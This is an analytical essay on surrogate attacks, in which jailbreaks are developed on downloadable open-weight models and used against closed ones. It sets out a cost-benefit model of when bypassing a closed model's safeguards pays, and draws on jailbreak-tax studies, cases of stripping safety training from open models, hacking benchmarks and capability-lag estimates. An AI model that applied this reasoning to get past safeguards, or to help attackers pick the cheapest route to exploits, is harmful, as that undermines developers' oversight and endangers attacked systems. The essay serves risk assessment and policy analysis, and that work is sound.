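# When capable open models make jailbreaking closed models unnecessary

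## What is a surrogate attack, and what else could an attacker do?

A surrogate attack is an attack on one artificial intelligence (AI) model that the attacker develops on another. The target is a model that its developer runs on its own servers and protects against misuse, such as a commercial chatbot. The surrogate is a model that anyone can download. The attacker finds inputs that get the surrogate to help with something harmful, then tries them on the target, hoping they will work there too. Because downloadable models have become much more capable, the attacker may instead get the harmful help directly from the downloaded model.

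### Open-weight and closed models

The models discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text and computer code, and that can now also operate a computer over many steps. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, such as a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model.

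The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access to models. The most restricted models have no outside users. Others are available only inside a particular application (the image generator Midjourney v7), through an API (Anthropic's Claude 4), or through an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own examples (OpenAI's GPT-5). People usually call all of these closed, but control over a closed model can still be fairly loose. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which researchers tampered with models through such fine-tuning services.

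The weights are public at all the remaining levels. The levels differ in whether the training data and code are also released, and under what licence. Most developers do not release the data and code, so "open-weight" is more accurate than "open source". These differences matter little to an attacker, because the weights are enough to run the model and a licence condition will not deter someone already planning a crime.

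Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold the weights back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai spent that time on safety evaluation with vetted security partners, then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference between closed and open models with two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do that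 with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month.

### Protections inside the weights and around them

Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In the most common method, people rate a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rate well. Developers also construct inputs that make the model fail and train it to handle them properly. All of this changes the weights, so a newly downloaded open-weight model may well refuse to help with a crime.

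However, the person who downloaded the copy can keep training it until it no longer refuses. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make the work difficult. How difficult it is now depends on money and skill. Casper and colleagues also report that people have already disabled the safeguards of thousands of open-weight text models and put the altered models online, so many attackers can skip the work.

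System-level safeguards are protections around a hosted model, such as classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for harmful content), monitoring of accounts for signs of misuse, identity checks and account bans. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of security exploits. These safeguards are not in the weights, so downloading a model's weights does not include them. A developer can publish a filter alongside an open model, which Casper and colleagues think is valuable for honest users, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave the filter out.

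Safety training and system-level safeguards affect whether a model gives help, not how capable it is. An attacker who removes an open model's refusals gets everything that model can do, but no more. Developers can limit capability directly by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. On the evidence that Casper and colleagues review, this filtering withstands later tampering fairly well when it removes a whole field of science, but poorly when it removes a narrow topic or is meant to instil a habit such as refusing.

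### Jailbreaks, and what a surrogate adds

A jailbreak is one or more inputs that get a safeguarded model to give help it should refuse. Jailbreaks exploit gaps in safety training or filters without changing the model's weights. Developers train models to resist known jailbreaks, and attackers look for new ones. Bengio and colleagues mention a project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from volunteers. They add that the best models now resist most well-known methods, but new ones keep appearing.

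In a surrogate attack, the attacker searches for jailbreaks on an open-weight model and then uses the results against a closed one. Searching directly on the closed model is harder because the attacker sees only its answers, every attempt passes through the developer's filters and leaves a record, and too many suspicious attempts can get the account banned. On an open-weight model, the attacker can observe the internal computations, measure how close an input came to working, and make as many attempts as the hardware allows without being monitored.

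Bengio and colleagues list this among the risks of publishing weights. They write that malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models, and that these flaws are harder to find using the closed models alone because their providers control and monitor use. They cite one industry-affiliated paper for this possibility.

The attack depends on the surrogate being similar to the target. Developers train their models on overlapping text with related methods, and some train one model on the outputs of another, so it is reasonable to expect shared weaknesses. An input that works on the surrogate may still fail on the target, because the two had different safety training. The attacker also learns little from the surrogate about the target's system-level safeguards, since these are not in any weights the attacker can inspect. For example, a classifier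 used only with the closed model can block a jailbreak that would have got past the safety training of both models.

### The routes to one harmful goal

Suppose an attacker wants a particular piece of harmful help. There are broadly four ways to go about getting it.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What stands in the way | Upper limit of the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an open-weight model directly | A download, and hardware of one's own or rented | Safety training, which the attacker can remove | The open model's ability |
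| Attack a closed model with a surrogate | An open-weight model that resembles the target, skill at developing attacks, access to the target | Safety training and system-level safeguards, and the chance that the attack does not carry over | The closed model's ability, less whatever the jailbreak spoils |
| Attack a closed model by queries alone | Access to the target, ingenuity, patience | Safety training and system-level safeguards, with every attempt on record | The closed model's ability, less whatever the jailbreak spoils |
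| Use no AI | Knowledge, search engines, accomplices or criminal suppliers | Ordinary limits of skill, time and money | What people could do before |

An attacker can sometimes use an open model directly, without tampering with it. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular ran the officially released GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks on computer networks, and the model refused none of them. It completed three of the 13 at least once, so in these tests the model was limited by ability rather than unwillingness. In a July 2026 assessment, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 was possibly more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that anyone who hosts the model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however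 robust they are.

Queries alone have worked surprisingly well. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they have ten attempts. That figure probably deserves somewhat less weight here because it appears beside results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. A model may resist hidden instructions better or worse than it resists a user who openly asks for harmful help. The figure also predates the closed models of 2026. Still, if queries succeed that often, a surrogate can add less to an attacker's chance of success.

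The option of using no AI matters because it sets the baseline for marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what attackers could already do with other available tools. If a search engine or a kit from a criminal forum is enough for an attack, neither an open model nor a jailbroken closed one adds much risk. Bengio and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on this reasoning, since a series of releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot.

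Attackers can mix these routes. Someone might do nine steps of a job with an open model and need a closed one only for the tenth, so a jailbreak would help only with that step. An attacker could also steal a closed model and use it much like an open-weight model, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

An open model, however capable, is no substitute for a closed model when the closed model is itself the target. For example, if a company has connected a closed model to its mailboxes and an attacker wants to turn that assistant against the company, an equally capable open model doesn't give the attacker access to the mailboxes. A surrogate could be useful there regardless of how open and closed models compare. The comparison matters when the attacker wants help from a model, which is the case considered here.

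### What the open model cannot supply

Getting past a closed model's safeguards takes effort and carries some risk of exposure, so a surrogate attack is only worthwhile when an open model can't give the same help directly. Its importance depends on how much better closed models are at the particular harmful task, and on how much of that advantage remains in a jailbroken answer. The advantage varies greatly between kinds of harm.

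A fraudulent email needs fluent prose, a plausible pretext and perhaps a translation, all of which open-weight models have been able to produce for some time. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for scams and fraud as well documented, though systematic data on how common it is remain scarce. A stronger closed model might write a slightly better email, but a fraudster seems unlikely to develop attacks on a surrogate for that small improvement.

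Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did much worse than the most capable closed models in a test of writing browser exploits, code that takes over a computer when its owner opens a malicious web page. In July 2026 CAISI (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on ExploitBench, which consists of 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and records how far a model gets towards a complete exploit. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 reached it on none of the 41 vulnerabilities. The most capable closed models reached it on 20 on average, with their system-level safeguards switched off so that the testers could see their full ability. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights, as TechInformed reports, but an attacker who downloaded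 them to write a browser exploit would have had good reason to want a closed model's help instead.

That reason weakened within weeks. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 built complete exploits on the same benchmark in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 of 410 for Anthropic's own closed model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells the closed competitor and was arguing that the release of GLM-5.3 was a cause for concern, which the near-tie supports, so the tests would be worth repeating independently. Mythos Preview also dated from the spring. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier.

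Newer closed models have gone further. In December 2026, AISI published results from a simulated company network that it had hardened against intrusion, with no planted path for an attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, which an outside attacker would first have to bypass, through a surrogate attack or another method.

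## When is it worth getting past a closed model's safeguards?

An attacker who could get the same help from an open model or a jailbroken closed one can compare how often each would produce a working result, and at what cost. The formulas below use this comparison to work out how far behind an open model has to be before a jailbreak is worthwhile. They are a simple illustration, not a published or tested account of how criminals decide, and few attackers would do such calculations.

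### The value of each route

The comparison needs these quantities:

- O is the open model's success rate on the task after someone has altered it so that it no longer refuses (a safeguard-removed model).
- C is the closed model's success rate with no safeguards in the way.
- p is the chance of getting past the closed model's safeguards.
- t is the jailbreak tax, the share of its ability that a model loses when it answers through a jailbreak.
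- kO and kC are the costs of the open and closed routes, including money, time and the risk of getting caught.

If a successful result is worth 1, and costs are in the same unit, then:

Value of the open route = O − kO

Value of the closed route = p × C × (1 − t) − kC

The jailbroken model succeeds at the rate C × (1 − t), and the attacker benefits only if the jailbreak works, which is why p multiplies the rest. When the two routes cost the same, the closed route is better if

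p × (1 − t) > O / C

Jailbreaking a closed model is worthwhile only if it gives the attacker a larger share of that model's ability than the open model can match. If the open model succeeds 90% as often as the closed one, a jailbreak that delivers less than 90% of the closed model's ability is wasted effort. If jailbreaking the closed model also costs more than using the open one, the jailbreak has to deliver an even larger share.

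For a long task, p is the chance of completing all of it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) counted how many messages, out of at most 300, each model completed on exploit-writing tasks before it refused or its safeguards cut it off. GLM-5.2 never refused. If each message to a closed model independently had a 99% chance of passing its safeguards, all 300 would pass only about 5% of the time. Real chances are not independent, since a classifier that misses one suspicious request will often miss similar ones. Even so, a jailbreak that reliably gets one answer may be of little use for a task that needs hundreds.

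C is hard for outsiders to measure. The best test would use a helpful-only model, a version without refusals that a developer keeps internally for testing. Its success rate is an upper limit on what a jailbreak can deliver, because a jailbreak only unlocks ability the model already has. CAISI came close to this by testing closed models with their system-level safeguards off, but the models kept their safety training, so any refusals would have lowered the measured C. CAISI didn't remove the open models' safety training either, so its figures for O may also be somewhat low.

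### What a surrogate adds

Surrogate uplift is the extra value an attacker gains by having a surrogate. Suppose an attacker using only queries gets past the safeguards with probability p, and a surrogate raises this to q. The uplift is the value of the attacker's best option at q minus the value of the best option at p.

If the open route is still worth more at q, the uplift is zero, because the attacker uses the open model with or without the surrogate attack. If the closed route was already worth more at p, the uplift is (q − p) × C × (1 − t), less the cost of developing the attack. If the surrogate attack makes the closed route worth more than the open one, the attacker gains only the difference in value between the two routes.

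### Two cases from a test of browser exploits

In Anthropic's test on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, so O is 12.2%, C is 13.7%, and O / C is about 0.89. Even if the jailbreak never failed, a tax above about 11% would erase the closed model's lead. With no tax, the jailbreak would still have to work about nine times in ten. Even a surrogate that raised the jailbreak's chance of success from 10% to 80% would therefore provide no uplift here, because the open model would still be the better choice.

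The closed model may not have had a lead. The two success rates differ by 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.3 points if the attempts were independent. Anthropic may also have scored the official release of GLM-5.3 rather than an altered copy, in which case refusals could have lowered O. That effect is probably small, because GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios that Irregular gave it. According to Kumari, Anthropic found that removing the model's refusals left its general scientific ability broadly similar.

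Kimi K3 is the opposite case. It scored 0 out of 41, while the most capable closed models scored 20, so O is 0 and C is about 49%. If the tax is 20% and p is 0.1, the closed route succeeds about 4% of the time (0.1 × 0.49 × 0.8). If a surrogate raises p to 0.4, success rises to about 16%. Because O is 0, the full increase of 12 percentage points counts as uplift.

Costs can reduce that uplift. If the closed route costs a tenth of what a working exploit is worth, it loses money at p = 0.1, so a sensible attacker does nothing. At p = 0.4, the expected profit is about 0.06 of the exploit's value. The surrogate has made the attack profitable, but the gain is half what it would be if the attack cost nothing.

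Kimi K3 had no successes in 41 tries, but that result is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of up to about 7%. At 7%, the open route would beat the closed one for p below about 0.18.

The closed-model success rates in the two cases, 14% and 49%, differ widely, probably because the testers used different closed models and settings. Comparing the open rate from one test with the closed rate from the other would be a mistake.

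The answer also depends on what the attacker counts as success. ExploitBench also gives credit for intermediate steps. On that measure, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading US models 76.2%. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, apparently on the same kind of measure. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* notes that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's results. CAISI and AISI ran Kimi K3 through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It finished one attempt in ten, while the best publicly released closed model finished seven in ten.

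This table shows how high p must be before the closed route pays in each comparison, if both routes cost the same.

| Comparison | Open model | Closed model | Lowest p, no tax | Lowest p, 20% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete browser exploit: GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview | 50 of 410 | 56 of 410 | 89% | Never pays |
| Partial progress on browser exploits: GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 | 54.4% | 78.0% | 70% | 87% |
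| Partial progress on browser exploits: Kimi K3 and leading US models | 32.2% | 76.2% | 42% | 53% |
| Simulated network attack: Kimi K3 and the best public closed model | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 14% | 18% |
| Complete browser exploit: Kimi K3 and the most capable closed models | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | Any | Any |

The partial-progress rows are rougher than the others because an average of intermediate steps is not a success rate, but they do suggest that skilled and unskilled attackers should choose differently. Kimi K3 is useful to an attacker who can finish a half-built exploit, so a closed model is the better choice for them only if the jailbreak is fairly reliable. An attacker who needs the finished exploit gets nothing from Kimi K3. Unskilled attackers therefore have the most to gain from a surrogate attack but are the least able to develop one.

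Memorisation may inflate all of these numbers. Help Net Security reports that in a separate Irregular test of finding bugs planted in open-source code, GLM-5.3 reconstructed code from memory, and this contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models. ExploitBench uses flaws that already have public fixes, so both O and C may be lower against an unpublished flaw, and the ratio between them could move either way.

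### How much ability a jailbreak costs

In the first case, a jailbreak tax (the performance a model loses when jailbroken) of 11% was enough to make jailbreaking not worthwhile. The tax is hard to measure directly because judging the quality of weapon instructions takes an expert, and there is usually no unrestricted version of the model for comparison. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, school arithmetic problems and competition mathematics.

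They made models refuse either by instructing them not to discuss the topic or by training them to refuse. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's own safety training and reworded arithmetic problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking. To check that odd wording alone did not confuse the model, they also reworded the problems to be about unicorns and magic potions, and used those answers as the baseline. They then ran eight kinds of jailbreak and compared the accuracy of the jailbroken answers with that of the unrestricted model.

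Their tax is the baseline accuracy minus the jailbroken accuracy, divided by the baseline accuracy. They compute jailbroken accuracy only on questions where the jailbreak got an answer, which keeps the tax separate from the jailbreak's success rate. Their measurements therefore fit exactly into the formula for the closed route, where the chance of a correct answer is p × C × (1 − t).

The jailbreak tax, or loss of accuracy, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two of the attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. An attacker with that loss would get about 73% of the model's ability, enough to beat GLM-5.3 in the second case but not the first. Attacks that substantially rewrote the request caused the largest losses. Some answers had the right form and detailed working but contained a mistake in the middle of the reasoning.

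A jailbreak's success rate, p, was largely unrelated to its tax, t, the fraction of the model's ability lost when the jailbreak works. The jailbreak that most often gets an answer may therefore be a poor choice, because the attacker obtains only p × (1 − t) of the model's ability. One attack on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B barely reduced the model's ability but succeeded on fewer than 20% of the biosecurity questions, so it delivered less than a fifth of that ability. The attack with a tax of about 91% on the arithmetic questions would have delivered less than a tenth even if it had always got an answer.

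The tax was not lower for larger models and did not clearly rise with harder questions, though one attack removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems. Refusal training did not cause the tax, since the model kept most of its ability when Nikolić and colleagues trained the refusals away again. Anyone who downloads an open model can do the same, which supports treating O as close to the model's full ability.

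These results come from 2024 models answering single questions on harmless subjects, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a long attack by a 2026 model. The earlier studies that Nikolić and colleagues review reached different results. StrongREJECT, a benchmark for judging jailbroken answers, showed that jailbreak techniques lower scores on a general knowledge test. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, showed little loss, but its developers tried only one jailbreak method. AgentHarm's tasks are closer to hacking, which suggests that jailbreaking would reduce a model's performance less there.

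CAISI found something similar to a tax in GLM-5.2, whose answers to hacking requests tended to be less detailed with a jailbreak. It gave the model 30 openly malicious requests with and without whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it, and counted how many of the relevant details each response contained. Jailbreaks often reduced the detail in answers to sensitive biology questions too. CAISI measured detail, not accuracy. GLM-5.2 also refused most of the hacking requests either way, so some of the loss may come from refusals, which belong in p. Even so, an attacker who uses a public jailbreak on a closed model may get less from it than they hoped.

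A surrogate might help an attacker reduce the tax as well as get past the safeguards. An attacker cannot tell how good a closed model's answer would have been without the jailbreak, but can compare an open model's jailbroken answers with those of a safeguard-removed copy and keep only the attacks that reduce quality little. This is an inference, and it assumes that an attack reduces quality by a similar amount on both models. If that held, cutting the tax from 26% to zero would raise success by about a third at the same p.

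### Repeated attempts

The formulas so far cover one attempt, but running an open model again is cheap. Anthropic spent $20.40 at Z.ai's prices on one exploit, which took the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash eight hours and a researcher 20 minutes. If attempts were independent, a model with success rate O would succeed at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − O)^n. A model that succeeds one time in 20 would then have a 64% chance over 20 attempts, compared with 16% for the closed route with a surrogate's help in the second case.

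In practice, attempts are not independent, because a model that lacks the idea a particular bug requires will probably lack it next time too. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of ExploitBench with three trials each. Across all the trials, Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities, although it succeeded in only about 14% of single attempts in Anthropic's later test. Repetition appears to have helped it a great deal, even allowing for differences between the two tests. But none of the other, weaker models that Cheng and colleagues ran under the standard set-up reached code execution on any vulnerability, despite having the same number of trials.

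Irregular's results support the same conclusion for longer attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, so that count already includes the benefit of repeated attempts. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models completed nine of ten and 12 of 12 in separate Irregular evaluations. The sets of scenarios differed, so the comparison is loose, but more retries are unlikely to close a gap that wide.

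More attempts help only if the attacker can tell which one worked. A would-be hacker can try each exploit on a machine at home. Someone following a model's advice on growing a pathogen would need laboratory work to check it, and each mistake would waste materials and weeks. A high success rate per attempt matters more in the pathogen case, which favours the stronger model.

An attacker can sometimes repeat attempts on a closed model too, because a jailbreak may keep working until the developer notices it. The attacker then needs to find it only once, and p applies to the jailbreak rather than to each attempt. Developers can shorten the time a jailbreak keeps working by monitoring accounts and blocking known attacks, so system-level safeguards affect how many useful attempts an attacker gets as well as whether the first one succeeds.

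### Which closed model the attacker can reach

Using a developer's best model for C often overstates what a jailbreak could gain. For example, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic released Mythos Preview, the closed model in the first case, only through Project Glasswing, a programme for trusted defenders. A criminal with an ordinary account could not send the model any message, so p is zero for that person and the near-tie with GLM-5.3 does not affect the choice.

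The publicly available models give a lower C. In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench's partial-progress measure, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 38.1%. A jailbreak of Mythos Preview would have to deliver more than 37% of the model's ability to be worthwhile, compared with 53% for GPT-5.5 and 56% for Opus 4.8. The threshold can also change with the task. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 48.4%, so an attacker limited to Opus 4.8 would need a jailbreak that delivered more than 81% of its ability.

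People without access to a restricted model can sometimes still get its abilities. CNA describes Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted organisations, as a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. Fable 5 users therefore have much the same model with added safeguards. This makes the Mythos 5 score a reasonable estimate of C, and getting past the safeguards could be worth a lot.

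### The closest surrogate may also be the closest substitute

Because a surrogate attack depends on the two models being alike, the open models that most resemble a closed model should make the best surrogates. If they also tend to match it in ability, attackers need them least as surrogates. This is an inference from the formulas, and the table below illustrates it with invented values for O and q. In the table, the closed model succeeds on 49% of tasks, the tax is 20%, and an attacker without a surrogate gets past the safeguards 10% of the time.

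| Open model | O | q, with the open model as surrogate | Success by the closed route | Surrogate uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0% | 15% | 6% | 2 points |
| Middling | 5% | 40% | 16% | 11 points |
| Nearly equal | 44% | 90% | 35% | 0 |

The weak open model is too different from the closed model to help much in jailbreaking it. The open model that nearly equals the closed one makes jailbreaks succeed nine times in ten, but using it directly works even better. Jailbreaking adds the most when the open model is of intermediate strength, similar enough to the closed model to help jailbreak it but too weak to do the task itself.

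The inference fails if models with similar abilities do not otherwise resemble each other. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but those techniques did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, so similar ability did not bring similar weaknesses. This is only weak evidence about surrogate attacks. The 100% came from a copy whose weights they had altered, which no outsider can do to Claude. They also did not develop the other techniques by searching on GLM-5.3 for attacks that would carry over, and a determined attacker who did so might have done better.

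A smaller open model trained on a closed model's answers could also refuse similar requests and use similar phrasing, while remaining far less capable. It would be a nearly ideal surrogate, because an attacker could study it to learn how to get past the closed model's safeguards but could not use it in place of the closed model.

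## How far behind are open models, and what does a lag in months mean?

An attacker deciding whether a jailbreak is worthwhile needs success rates on one particular task. Public discussion mostly uses a single number, the capability lag, which is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open model that performs as well. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), AI leaders and policymakers in the United States took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, until Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Estimates made during 2026 range from about two to ten months. Some of that spread comes from comparing different models, but even for the same model, changing the method can nearly double the estimate.

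### The estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had been an average of three months behind the best closed ones since January 2023. It repeated the analysis in May 2026 for the year so far and found an average lag of four months. Its dated list of findings, *Open-weight models*, had no newer general estimate as of late November.

CAISI estimates longer lags. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier, meaning the best models available. In July, CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open model at the time, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2 came out in June, six months after GPT-5.2's release in December 2025.

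In the newest estimate, from 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on the Progress Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

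The lag may soon grow. In late November, Tom's Hardware suggested in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because the US had tightened chip controls and Western developers were making distillation (training one model on another's outputs) harder. That is a projection, and a few days later Raschka put the best Chinese model three months behind.

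### How Epoch measures the lag

Epoch AI finds that tests of AI models tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. No single test therefore covers the whole period since 2023, so Epoch combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests, from school mathematics to chess puzzles. If a model has several scores on a test, Epoch keeps the highest.

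The statistical method, item response theory, comes from education, where examiners want to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates C, D and α together from the observed scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The numbers are meaningful only relative to each other.

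Epoch AI converted scores into a lag in months for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open model released by then and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time from that date to the day being measured, and it averaged four months.

"Not significantly better" is a standard generous to open models. Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times, refitted the index each time, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to exceed the closed model's, the average lag grew to six months.

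Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published on 20 April 2026, illustrates the stricter standard. It scored 151.6 on the index, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November 2025 (153.5). It was therefore at least five months behind on the day of its release. By 28 May it was more than six months behind, only because time had passed.

Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro grew in the same way, from 64 days at release to 93 days on 3 December. A model's lag is smallest on the day it is released. Epoch's daily average includes the time between releases, so it better describes what an attacker can get on an ordinary day.

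Epoch also reports the gap in index points, giving about 7 in October 2025 and 8 in May 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. These figures are hard to compare over time. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that Epoch fits the index to all its data at once, so old scores can change when new results arrive. In October 2025, 7 points was roughly the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in the data behind the May estimate, the two models are less than 3 points apart.

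### CAISI's scale

CAISI also uses item response theory, but in a simpler form. It gives each model a capability θ and each question or task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

This version has no slope parameter, so every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well. CAISI fitted the overall scale to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, then looked for the earlier model whose capability was closest to GLM-5.2's.

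The formula implies that the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). CAISI reports capability on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten, so a model d points stronger has 10^(d/400) times the odds on any task. Tenfold odds produce fewer than ten times as many successes. This table applies the formula to a closed model and an open model 400 points weaker. The last column is O / C, the share of the closed model's ability that a jailbreak must deliver to be worthwhile at equal cost.

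| Difficulty of the task | Closed model succeeds | Open model succeeds | O / C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 91% | 0.92 |
| Medium | 50% | 9% | 0.18 |
| Hard | 10% | 1% | 0.11 |

The same capability gap between an open and a closed model can make jailbreaking the closed one nearly pointless for an easy harmful task and attractive for a hard one. So even a perfect measurement of general capability would not be enough to determine whether an attacker needs the closed model, because that also depends on how hard the task is.

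### How much ability is in a month?

The same lag in months can mean a small or a large gap in ability, because models don't improve at a steady pace. In Epoch AI's May data, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126.0, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, scored 129.4, a gain of 3.4 points in 20 months. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored 142.8 in December 2024, about 13 points higher than the GPT-4o version released four weeks earlier.

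The pace has varied since then too. OpenAI's releases gained 2.7 points in just under four months from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 in August, and 5.2 points in the four and a half months from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. An open model four months behind would have trailed by nearly twice as many points at the end of the later period as at the end of the earlier one.

AI ability can jump more in one field than it does overall. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever recorded. An open model released that June with the hacking ability of a February model was about four months behind, but it lacked the gains made in April.

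How much difference a gap makes also depends on the test. Epoch AI gives a slope of 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. If a closed model scores 50% on two tests with these slopes, then by Epoch's formula an open model 8 points behind would score about 16% on the steeper one and about 35% on the other.

A short lag may also be a poor measure of whether a model is useful. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models* (2026), found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that businesses pay Anthropic for. The claim about R1 is surely exaggerated, but an attacker also needs a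 model that can do the task at hand. A model two months behind is no help if neither it nor the closed model can do that task, but one a year behind may be enough for an easy crime.

### The same two models on different tests

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of test matters. The last column below gives the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview in CAISI's units, converted with the odds formula. The conversion is rough for the two coding tests because CAISI reports the share of test cases passed, not the share of tasks completed.

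| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Gap to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public, science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 92.9% | About 35 points |
| FrontierScience (public, harder science problems) | 74.5% | 79.5% | 83.0% | About 90 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (public, fixing software) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 89.6% | About 180 points |
| PortBench (unpublished, rewriting software) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 80.1% | About 300 points |

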